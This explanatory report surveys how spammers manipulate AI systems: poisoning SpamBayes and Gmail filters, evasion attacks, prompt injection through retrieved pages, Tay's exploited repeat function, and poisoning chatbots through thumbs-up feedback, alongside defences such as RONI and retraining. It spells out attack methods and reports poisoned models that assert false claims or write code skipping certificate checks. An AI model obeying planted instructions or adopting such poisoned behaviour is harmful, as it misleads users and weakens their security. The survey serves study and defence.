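# Spamming into AI: how spammers manipulate AI systems, and what defences exist

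## What it means to spam an AI system

Spamming into AI means feeding an AI system unwanted content so that the system behaves as the spammer wants. The computer scientist Emilio Ferrara coined the phrase in *The History of Digital Spam* (2019) to distinguish spam that targets AI systems from "spamming with AI", in which the spammer uses AI as a tool. Ferrara's examples of spamming with AI include face-swapped videos and mass phone calls from a synthetic voice that passes for a person.

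Ferrara's definition of spam is broad enough to cover both. He defines it as any attempt to manipulate a system of people and technology by injecting unsolicited or undesired content, for the spammer's benefit, so as to steer "the behavior of humans or the system itself". Most of the history he recounts is about steering humans. The earliest case he records is an advertisement that Digital Equipment Corporation sent in 1978 to over 400 users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and it could work only if somebody read it. The immediate target of search-engine spam, which he dates from 1998, was a machine. Spammers built link farms, clusters of pages that link to one another, because search engines counted links when they ranked sites. A person still chose from the list of results the search engine returned.

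These attacks existed before Ferrara classed them as spam, alongside junk email and fake reviews. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces tricks against machine-learning spam filters to research from 2004, and the corruption of such filters' training data to 2008. Ferrara named two routes by which a spammer can attack a system, which are putting unwanted information into the data it learns from and showing it manipulated inputs once it has finished learning. Two more routes matter today, and understanding how they differ requires knowing how a model is made and what happens when people use it.

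### Training a model and using it

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. In training, a developer supplies examples with the right answers, and a program adjusts the parameters step by step until the model's outputs are close to those answers. In symbols, the program looks for the parameters θ that minimise the sum of J(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its right answer, f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's output and J is a measure of error. The developer then usually keeps θ fixed and uses the model on new inputs, which is called deployment.

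A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as junk or wanted. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns by predicting the next word or word fragment in a passage of text, and the right answer is the one that actually comes next. Developers collect much of this text from the web, in quantities too large for any staff to read. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion of these words and fragments for training.

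Outside content can enter an AI system through its training data, the items it is asked to judge, the pages it fetches while preparing an answer, and the notes an assistant keeps about its user. Ferrara's account covers only the first two.

### Training data and the item being judged

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves differently. In the notation above, the attacker changes some of the pairs xᵢ, yᵢ, and the developer then trains the model on them. For example, a hotel owner might slip hundreds of invented rave reviews into the text a travel site uses to train its rating model. Ferrara described data poisoning in general terms, as a way to make a system learn biases the spammer chooses, but gave no incident.

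A backdoor is a behaviour, introduced by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US road signs that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they bore a trigger such as a yellow Post-it note. The classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on pictures without the trigger, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary signs would have found nothing wrong. The attacker in this experiment is the company that trains the classifier, so it can change any part of the training. A spammer on the open web has a harder job because they must get their examples into data that someone else collects, filters and trains on.

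In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training alone and shapes an input so that an already trained model misjudges it. For example, a sender of junk mail might write "fr3e m0ney" to get past a filter. Ferrara's example, which also involves a stop sign, comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues stuck black and white patches resembling graffiti on a real stop sign. Their classifier output "Speed Limit 45" for every image in the laboratory and for 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

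The patches came out of a calculation that mirrors training. Training holds the examples still and searches for parameters. Eykholt and colleagues held the parameters still and searched for a change δ to the picture x that makes the following quantity small:

λ‖δ‖ + J(f_θ(x + δ), y*)

Here y* is the wrong answer that the attacker wants, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily that size is penalised. To make the method work on physical signs, the researchers averaged the error over views of the sign from many distances and angles, confined δ to patches on the sign's surface, and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The method requires full access to the model's parameters. Gu and colleagues did not need this calculation for the Post-it, because they had trained their model to respond to it.

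Eykholt and colleagues tested their stop sign attack on a classifier they had built themselves, which labels a cropped picture of a sign, whereas a car in real traffic must first find the sign in the scene. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four commercial car models, using patches meant to make the cars miss stop signs and speed limits. The patches had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method. One likely reason is that the cars' software stores a detected sign until the car has passed it, so an attack that hides a sign has to work throughout the approach, while one that makes a car register a nonexistent sign needs to work only once. Consistent with this, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025)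 reports that fake signs made production cars display a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" warning in 97% of runs. Ferrara's example, in which a machine classifies a stop sign as a speed limit, establishes the mechanism but gives little indication of how often it would succeed on a road, and neither test reproduces it.

People who evade filters for money seem to do so without mathematical optimisation. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that steal passwords. Researchers found 100 samples that attackers had manipulated among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation.

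### Retrieved pages and assistant memory

A language model's parameters reflect its training data, so they don't cover recent events. Many systems therefore add retrieval, which means they fetch documents and give them to the model to use in its answer. When somebody asks a chatbot whether a museum is open on Monday, the system may search the web, copy text from the museum's page into the model's input, and have the model answer from that. A false page fetched this way fits Ferrara's idea of manipulated inputs only loosely, because his attacker presents an item for the machine to classify, while a retrieved page is used as evidence in an answer to someone else, who may never open the page.

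Retrieval also allows prompt injection, in which the model treats planted text as an instruction instead of as material to read. A hotel's page might contain a line telling any AI assistant to rank that hotel first. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the fetched page through one channel, a weakness whose consequences a later section covers. NIST distinguishes direct prompt injection, which the system's own user types in, from indirect prompt injection, which arrives through a document that a third party controls. Only the indirect kind involves planted text, so "prompt injection" means that kind from here on.

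Assistant memory is the notes an AI assistant keeps about a user and applies in later conversations. For example, an assistant that has noted that a user is vegetarian will suggest recipes without meat a month later. If planted text adds a note to this memory, the note can affect answers long after the page or message containing the text is gone.

### One seller, four routes

Imagine a man who sells a worthless capsule for stiff knees and wants AI systems to help him.

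He might begin with training data, writing several hundred forum posts in which invented customers report climbing stairs without pain, and waiting for a developer's software to collect them. The price need not stop him, since research reported by IEEE Spectrum estimated that poisoning 0.01% of either of two web-scale datasets would have cost $60 in 2022. But he cannot tell whether anyone has collected the posts, whether a filter has removed them, or when the next model will appear. If the posts do shift the model, everyone who uses it gets the shifted answers, and deleting the posts afterwards does not undo the change, because the model's parameters already reflect them. More ambitiously, he could try to create a backdoor by pairing the capsule with one unusual phrase for knee pain throughout his posts, hoping that the model will recommend it only to people who use that phrase. Tests with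 ordinary questions would then fail to reveal the manipulation.

Now he lists the capsule on an online marketplace, where a classifier rejects advertisements that make medical claims. It rejects "Cures arthritis", so he misspells the phrase, moves the claim into a slightly blurred picture, and resubmits until the listing passes. This is evasion. Unlike poisoning, it lets him see the result within minutes and try as many times as the marketplace allows. But he gains less, because only one listing gets through. The classifier treats every other listing as before, and the marketplace can retrain it next week.

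To use the retrieval route, the spammer needs no access to anyone's model and may need only one page. He publishes a comparison of knee supplements with his own capsule at the top, which gives the model false evidence to weigh. The page can work as soon as search engines list it, but only on questions for which an AI system fetches it, and it competes with the other material fetched. It stops influencing new answers when systems no longer fetch it. He can also add a line of white text on a white background that instructs AI systems to call the capsule the first choice of doctors. This is prompt injection, and it works only if the model follows the instruction.

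A spammer who targets an assistant's memory is trying to influence a later conversation. His planted text has to make the assistant save a note, for instance that this user trusts his shop on health matters. He reaches people one at a time this way, fewer than he would by poisoning a model. But the note can influence the answer to the user's next question about back pain or sleep even if the system hasn't fetched any of his pages, and it stays until somebody finds and deletes it.

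The same sales pitch thus leaves traces in four places, and cleaning one does little about the others. For example, even a perfectly filtered training set does not protect against a false page published after the training data was collected.

### What counts

This report counts something as spamming an AI system if someone plants content to change what the system outputs. A chatbot that confuses two medicines because their names look alike doesn't count, because nobody planted anything to cause the error. NIST similarly excludes failures that arise without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. Someone who breaks into a server and edits a model's parameters is an attacker, but not a spammer, because they have planted no content. Using a chatbot to write fake reviews for human shoppers is spamming with AI rather than spamming an AI system, however many reviews there are. The capsule seller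 does both if he has a chatbot write his comparison page and then publishes it for other chatbots to fetch.

A similar phrase has a narrower meaning in computer security. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, describes flooding an AI detector with junk so that it raises many more false alarms and analysts waste time checking them. In the cases that follow, the spammer instead wants the output itself, such as a blocked email, a repeated claim or a recommended product.

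The "in order to" part of the test is hard to apply because it requires knowing why a page was written. A page that praises the capsule might come from a sincere customer, a seller writing for people, or a seller writing for chatbots, and the wording may be identical in all three cases. An experimenter who plants a page knows why it is there. When researchers find content they didn't plant, they can often show that a chatbot repeats it, but it is much harder to establish that anyone put it there for a chatbot to repeat.

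## Poisoned spam filters: SpamBayes and Gmail

A spam filter that keeps learning has to learn from the mail people receive, and spammers write much of that mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that a spammer could use this to disable SpamBayes, a free filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. The attack works even if SpamBayes labels every attack email as spam, because the filter then learns to treat the ordinary words in those emails as signs of spam.

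### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives each token w a score based on how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail:

P_S(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set (the H stands for "ham", programmers' word for legitimate mail). N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those messages that contain w. A word scores 1 if it appears only in spam, 0 if it appears only in legitimate mail, and 0.5 if it is equally common in both.

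Suppose SpamBayes has learned from 1,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages, and the word "invoice" appears in 20 of the legitimate ones and none of the spam. Its score is 0. A spammer then sends 20 messages containing "invoice", and the filter learns them as spam. The number of spam messages, N_S, is now 1,020, and the score rises to 20,000 / (20,000 + 20,400), or about 0.50. If the 20 messages also contain "gasket", a rarer word that appears in only 2 legitimate messages and no earlier spam, its score rises from 0 to 20,000 / (20,000 + 2,040), or about 0.91. The attack raises the scores of rare words more because fewer legitimate messages contain them to offset the new spam.

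A raw score can rest on very little evidence. For example, a word that has appeared once, in a single spam message, scores 1. SpamBayes therefore pulls each score towards a default value x:

f(w) = [s / (s + N(w))] · x + [N(w) / (s + N(w))] · P_S(w)

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, and s is the number of messages the default counts as. If x is 0.5 and s is 1, the smoothed score of "gasket" rises from 0.17 before the attack to 0.89 after it, so smoothing gives little protection.

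To judge a whole email E, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with Fisher's method, a statistical procedure for pooling independent pieces of evidence:

H(E) = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ log f(w))

I(E) = (1 + H(E) − S(E)) / 2

Here n is the number of tokens used, χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, and S(E) is H(E) with f(w) replaced by 1 − f(w). H(E) is close to 0 when the token scores are lower than chance would explain, and S(E) is close to 0 when they are higher. The message score I(E) therefore runs from 0 for mail that looks legitimate to 1 for mail that looks like spam. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

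A hypothetical supplier's email with five usable tokens, each with the same history as "gasket", would score 0.03 before the attack and be classified as legitimate. After the attack, it would score 0.99 and go to the spam folder. The word "invoice" wouldn't lower the email's score, because its own score of 0.50 is in the range that the filter ignores.

### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

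Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker can write the body of an email but not its headers, and that the victim's filter always learns the attack emails as spam. Adding a word to an attack email raises that word's spam score without lowering the score of any other word in the email. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore does best to include every possible word.

The dictionary attack approximates this. In one version, each attack email contained all 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary. In another, it contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, including slang and misspellings. The researchers trained SpamBayes on attack emails mixed with 10,000 other messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on archived email from the energy company Enron. They then tested the filter on legitimate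 messages it had not seen.

With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet version caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. At that error rate, most people would gain nothing by keeping the filter on. If they switch it off, they see all the ordinary spam too, which benefits the spammer.

The 1% figure understates the attack's size because it is a share of messages, and each attack email was as long as a novel. With 204 attack emails, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, which implies about three times as many with 101. A limit on the length of training messages would probably have weakened this version. However, Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker might be able to send shorter emails containing only the most frequent words without making the attack much less effective.

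In a focused attack, the attacker tries to hide one particular message. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a client from receiving rival bids could send the client spam that mentions the rivals' names, products and employees. By the time a real bid arrives, the filter has learned to associate its words with spam.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, using an inbox of 5,000 messages and 300 attack emails. (The paper calls this 16% of the inbox, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target email, the filter classified 60% of the targets differently. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. Sending fewer emails did less damage. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

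These were simulations on archived mail, so they don't show that spammers were doing this. They also tested a filter that relies entirely on learned scores, whereas others, such as SpamAssassin, combine a learned component with other checks. Some earlier evidence suggested that the effect did not require a whole dictionary. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests in which common words reduced a filter's precision (the share of messages labelled as spam that really were spam), from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other.

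### Two defences and their costs

One defence proposed alongside those two tests is to ignore common words, or set their scores to a neutral 0.5, because any attacker can guess that a victim uses them. The filter would then rely on words particular to its user. This defence would not stop a dictionary attack, which includes rare words too.

Nelson and colleagues instead proposed testing each email before the filter learns from it, a defence they called Reject on Negative Impact, or RONI. The program draws a training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50 from existing mail. It trains the filter once with the new email and once without it, then compares the errors on the validation set. It does this for five random draws and discards the email if it adds too many errors on average. The small training set matters because one bad message among 10,000 would have no visible effect.

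RONI caught every dictionary attack email in the experiment and wrongly rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. On average, each attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. But RONI could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam. A focused attack is meant to make the filter misclassify an email that has not arrived yet, so the validation set may contain nothing that reveals the harm.

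It also takes a lot of computation. In this set-up, the filter has to classify 250 validation messages for every email it vets, even if it reuses the results from training without that email. In an essay that 150sec republished, Gautham Koorma judged the method too computationally demanding to use at scale, though he gave no figures.

The dynamic threshold defence leaves the corrupted scores alone and moves the cut-offs between legitimate, unsure and spam. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as legitimate mail, so the two might still be separable at a higher cut-off. The program trains the filter on half of the messages and scores the other half. For each possible cut-off t, it then calculates

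g(t) = spam below t / (spam below t + legitimate mail above t)

The value g is spam's share of the messages on the wrong side of the cut-off. The program sets the lower and upper thresholds where g is 0.05 and 0.95, or 0.10 and 0.90. With these thresholds, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam and labelled only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it labelled almost all spam as unsure too, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training set. The user would get their legitimate mail back but would have to sort out the spam by hand.

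### Evasion, and why filters keep retraining

Experiments on evasion show why a filter that is trained once and never updated would fail, even though it would avoid this kind of poisoning.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). Their filter used naive Bayes, which treats words as independent pieces of evidence. It gives each word a weight, log[P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate)], and labels a message as spam if the sum of the weights is high enough. Words typical of legitimate mail have negative weights, so a spammer can lower the total by adding them. In the experiment, the spammer lost 1 unit for each added word and gained 20 for each message that got through, so adding as many as 20 words was worthwhile.

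The test data came from a linguistics mailing list and included 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of them when the spammer left them unchanged and all 481 when the spammer added words. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for such changes. For each incoming message, it identifies the original spam messages that the spammer could have altered to produce that message, and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam. This filter missed 93 messages when the spammer added words. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, it missed 164 and the ordinary filter missed 408.

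These results assume that each side knows the other's costs, and that the spammer knows the original filter exactly but doesn't realise it has changed. A real spammer would notice and adapt. When both sides kept adapting in a simplified version of the game, it never settled. Words that the spammer overused in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they then looked legitimate again.

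Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but maximum entropy chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

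Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers were already using so many of them. The most common words in English texts worked, but it took about 850 or more of them. The best guesses were words that are frequent in news articles or Usenet posts and rare in spam.

A spammer who can send test messages to the filter does much better. They start with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, then change one word at a time until they have a blocked message and an accepted message that differ by a single word. The blocked message is now close to the filter's boundary between spam and legitimate mail. The spammer then tests each word in a dictionary by adding it to that message on its own, and any word that gets the message accepted is a good word. A longer procedure compares good words against spammy ones to find the strongest good words.

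| Spammer's method | Words to add, naive Bayes | Words to add, maximum entropy | Average test messages sent (naive Bayes; maximum entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from public texts and spam archives | 112 | 149 | None |
| Test words until enough of them work | 59 | 20 | 3,083; 4,262 |
| Test words and keep the strongest | 29 | 9 | 61,982; 68,987 |

Sending 60,000 test messages might be worthwhile for a spammer who plans to send 10 million, but not for one attacking a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts. Webmail made testing easy because anyone could open an account and see what arrived. Libbey (2004), who managed Yahoo Mail's anti-spam product, listed this in *Yahoo! SpamGuard* among the reasons spammers targeted the service.

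The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. Without it, their active attacks reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63% to nearly 100%. After retraining on messages that included the modified spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. This works only if the provider can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, as Lowd and Meek assumed. Retraining also requires the filter to keep learning from spammers' mail, which makes poisoning possible.

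### False reports to Gmail

In the SpamBayes attacks, the training labels were correct because the attack emails really were spam. Large webmail providers also learn from users who click "report spam" or "not spam", so a spammer with enough accounts can supply false labels. Nelson and colleagues had noted that attacks could be more powerful if the attack emails entered the training set as legitimate mail. In a follow-up, *Misleading learners* (2009), they demonstrated such an attack, which delivers spam to the victim's inbox.

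Suppose "miracle" appears in 100 of 1,000 spam messages and in none of 1,000 legitimate ones. The SpamBayes formula gives the word a score of 1. If the filter is then trained on another 100 messages containing "miracle" that are labelled legitimate, the score drops to about 0.52, and the word no longer counts against a message. Webmail providers' filters are more complicated, but false labels can mislead any system that learns from them.

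Spammers were already doing this by 2011. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of voting data from a large webmail provider and described what they called vote gaming. Spammers used bots to control large numbers of compromised accounts, then used those accounts to vote "not spam" on spam. The false votes let the spammers keep sending spam from the same IP addresses for longer. Existing detection methods missed the fraud, so Ramachandran and colleagues developed one that looks for clusters of accounts.

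The number of accounts matters because large providers handle so much mail. Yahoo Mail was receiving billions of spam messages a day in 2004, according to Libbey. If a spammer needed to control 1% of the training messages, as in the SpamBayes experiment, that would be 10 million messages for every billion.

Google's Elie Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to poison Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is much better evidence that spammers intend to poison filters than the SpamBayes experiments are, since spammers were attacking a filter in use. But Bursztein did not say whether any attempt changed what Gmail let through.

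He recommended three protections against such attacks. One is to limit how much any user or IP address can contribute to the training data, for instance by giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. Another is to run the newly trained filter alongside the old one on the same traffic and compare their verdicts. The third is to keep a fixed collection of known attacks and normal mail, and refuse to release a filter that misclassifies them.

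Testing against a fixed collection resembles RONI, but it takes far less computation because developers test each new version of the filter instead of each message. Like RONI, it would probably miss an attack aimed at one company's bids unless the collection happened to contain similar mail.

Spammers also tried to evade Gmail's filter. According to Bursztein, one spammer noticed that when an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last copy. He added an invisible first part full of reputable web domains, hoping the filter would count them in the message's favour. This is a good-word attack in which the recipient never sees the good words. Such tricks could fail partly because Gmail combined several classifiers with a sender-reputation system, so a message that fooled one component still had to get past the others.

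### Mail filters in 2026

The SpamBayes experiments and the Gmail disclosures are old, but good-word attacks have outlived the filters they were designed for. In July 2026, *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых* (Antipov, 2026) reported that text salting, a trick from the 2000s, had fooled an AI mail filter. In text salting, a spammer mixes irrelevant text into a message to confuse the filter. A filter based on a language model may also be open to prompt injection, which a later section covers.

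Spammers can also buy tools for active testing. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes TheMailer, a $6,000 kit designed to test scam emails against spam filters and have a chatbot rewrite the blocked ones until they get through. Lowd and Meek's attacker had to find good words by adding them one at a time, whereas a chatbot can reword the whole message and keep it readable. A buyer of the kit therefore uses AI to write spam while also manipulating the AI that filters it. The description covers what the kit is designed to do, not its measured success rate.

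Gmail still combines several kinds of evidence to identify spam. La Opinión's *Gmail se está llenando de spam y no es tu culpa* (2026) lists the sender's reputation, typical spam patterns, the content of the message, what users report as spam, and internal rules. Spammers could therefore still try to poison the filter with false reports. How well this works depends on how much weight Google gives user reports and how well it detects false ones.

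In January 2026, La Opinión reported a failure of Gmail's filtering system that let promotions and possible scams into many users' main inboxes. Some users also saw a banner warning that Gmail had not finished checking a message for spam or malware. Google acknowledged a problem on its service status page, and La Opinión attributed it to a fault in the filtering system, not an attack, though successful poisoning could have let through the same junk.

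## Chatbots that learn from their users: Microsoft's Tay and poisoned feedback

Spammers tried to mislead Gmail's filter by clicking "not spam" on junk. A chatbot that learns from its users is open to similar manipulation, because strangers supply the conversations and often rate the answers. The usual example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist abuse on Twitter within a day of its launch in March 2016. Many of its worst posts were text that users had told it to repeat, which is a simpler explanation than the common one that users taught it to be abusive. A 2025 experiment with votes gives better evidence that users can change a chatbot for everyone.

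### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search team released Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Tay imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American woman, and Microsoft described it as research on "conversational understanding". According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Microsoft built Tay's language skills from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians.

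The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from tweets and from posts on /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. The first thread about Tay began at 11:00, and users spent the next few hours sending it offensive messages more or less at random, with little effect. At about 16:50, someone discovered that Tay would post whatever text followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, instructions appeared on /pol/ with proof that they worked.

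Tay went on to post a denial of the Holocaust, a call for genocide and an insult to Zoe Quinn, a game developer whom online harassers often targeted. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets and took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016).

Microsoft's explanation changed over two days. On 24 March, it said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns" and reflected how people were talking to it. The same day, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and said that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, which he put down to a "critical oversight".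 The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out that he did not say what Microsoft had overlooked.

### Did users teach Tay its abuse?

A "repeat after me" function requires no learning, because the program can copy the user's text into a post without changing a parameter or storing anything for later. According to Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets*, some of the offensive posts came from such requests, apparently including the call for genocide, but others did not. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had written. Supplying text to make the bot post it counts as spamming an AI system, but it is data poisoning only if the text also changed how Tay answered later.

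Tay wrote some posts without such a request. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Verge also found that, within 15 hours, Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had posted "i love feminism now".

Tay may have learned posts like these from the trolls, but they could have other causes. Its original training data came from the public and may have contained similar statements. Exploring Possibility Space suggested that the Gervais reply was an ordinary error by a program that assembles sentences from a large body of text, where Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism often occur together. Other replies look scripted. After users pressed Tay to support Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the games industry, it began sending almost identical posts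 condemning the campaign. The Washington Post took this as a sign that Microsoft's staff had stepped in.

Later accounts often treat Tay's learning as established. Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020), in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, state that Tay learned the phrases it repeated and added them to its vocabulary, but they give no example of a repeated phrase coming back in a later conversation. *Exploring Possibility Space* had made the same claim in 2016, but its author withdrew it after searching for posts that reused the text and finding none.

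It is also unclear what Microsoft meant by learning. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. A bot that does this can become ruder to a rude user without speaking differently to anyone else. This reading also fits a developer's description, quoted by Walker (2016) in Reason magazine, that the more you talk to Tay, the better it can speak "to you".

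To find out whether users had taught Tay anything, a researcher could ask it the same questions from new accounts before and after the attack, or trace an offensive post back to messages in its training logs. But Tay is offline, and the public record contains tweets and screenshots, not logs. Trolls posted many of the screenshots and could have left out their request that Tay repeat their words. This evidence shows that the repeat function produced some of the abuse, but not how much, if anything, Tay learned from one user and then said to another.

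### How a rating becomes training data

Today's chatbots can also learn from users, though more slowly, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside their answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) says that AI companies periodically update their models with this feedback, and cites OpenAI as an example.

A user types a prompt x, the model generates an answer y, and the user clicks a button, which the company can record as f = 1 for approval or f = −1 for disapproval. The company collects many of these records, often alongside ratings from paid annotators. It then trains the model further to make approved answers more probable and rejected answers less probable, a step called preference tuning. Once the company releases the updated model, the ratings affect all its users, including those who have never rated an answer.

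In the original method, the developer trains a second model to predict people's ratings, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that this second model scores highly. Newer methods leave out the second model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) suits thumbs-up buttons better because it needs only single answers marked good or bad. KTO looks for parameters θ that minimise the average of

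1 − σ(f · β · [r_θ(x, y) − z₀(x)])

r_θ(x, y) = log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the original model does. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, β sets how much a change in probability matters, and z₀ measures how far the model has drifted from the original overall.

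Suppose a user approves an answer and training doubles its probability. Then r rises from 0 to log 2, or about 0.69. With β at 0.1 and z₀ at 0, the quantity to be minimised falls from 0.50 to 0.48, so training keeps making the answer more probable. If the user had disapproved, the quantity would have risen to 0.52, and training would have made the answer less probable. No term in the formula depends on whether the answer is true.

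### Voting for an imaginary animal

Users can vote only on what the model generates, so an attacker must first get it to give the false answer. Hillel and colleagues did this by asking the model to toss a coin. In one prompt, they told it to describe a "wag" as an animal from the African jungle that likes eating apples if the coin landed heads, and to say that no such species is recognised if it landed tails. The attacker approves the false answer whenever it appears. This is similar to "repeat after me", except that the vote can carry the repeated words into the model's training.

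The coin makes both answers likely, so training on the vote can make the false one more probable. If the attacker simply ordered the model to repeat the claim, the false answer would already be almost certain, and training could hardly increase its probability. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time in this test. Zephyr-7B-beta, the small open model used in the main experiments, included it in 68% of its answers. At that rate, an attacker would need about 300 prompts to collect 200 false answers to approve.

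Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for honest users. They then asked the model, without mentioning a coin, to choose between a false statement about wags and a true one. It chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, about the same as random guessing. When the attacker added the question "What is a Wag?" to the end of the coin prompt, the figure rose to 65%.

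The attack worked better with false financial news, raising the model's rate of choosing claims such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500, an index of US shares, from 34% to 80.7%. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, not their share of the total. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the ordinary ratings are about other things and don't counteract the poisoned ones. In SpamBayes, by contrast, legitimate emails containing a word bring its score back down.

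These results come from questions with two possible answers, but people usually ask chatbots open questions. The attack mostly failed to spread false facts in answers to those. The model gave its usual answers about wags and financial news even after training on 5,000 ratings, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, 16% of its answers contained the false content.

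Insecure code was much easier to promote. The attacker approved programs that contact a website without checking its security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. After only 200 poisoned ratings, the model left out the check in 60% of its answers to open coding requests. Hillel and colleagues conclude that strengthening something a model already does is easier than making it assert a new fact. If so, a spammer might promote a known brand more easily than an invented one, though the experiments did not include product recommendations.

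In the main experiments, the attack barely changed the model's scores on a general knowledge test, so a developer who checked only those scores would probably miss it.

The set-up was easier to attack than a commercial chatbot would be. Hillel and colleagues generated the rating records with a program instead of submitting votes to a live service, and no filter removed any before training. A company could easily notice one account sending hundreds of prompts about tossing a coin. The training method matters too. Hillel and colleagues report figures of 11% for two-choice questions and 5% for open ones with DPO. They call these effects comparable to KTO's, but the effects are far smaller. The experiments show that false ratings can change a small model that trains on all of them. Whether one user could do the same to a commercial chatbot depends on safeguards that the researchers could not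 test.

### Finding the users who lie

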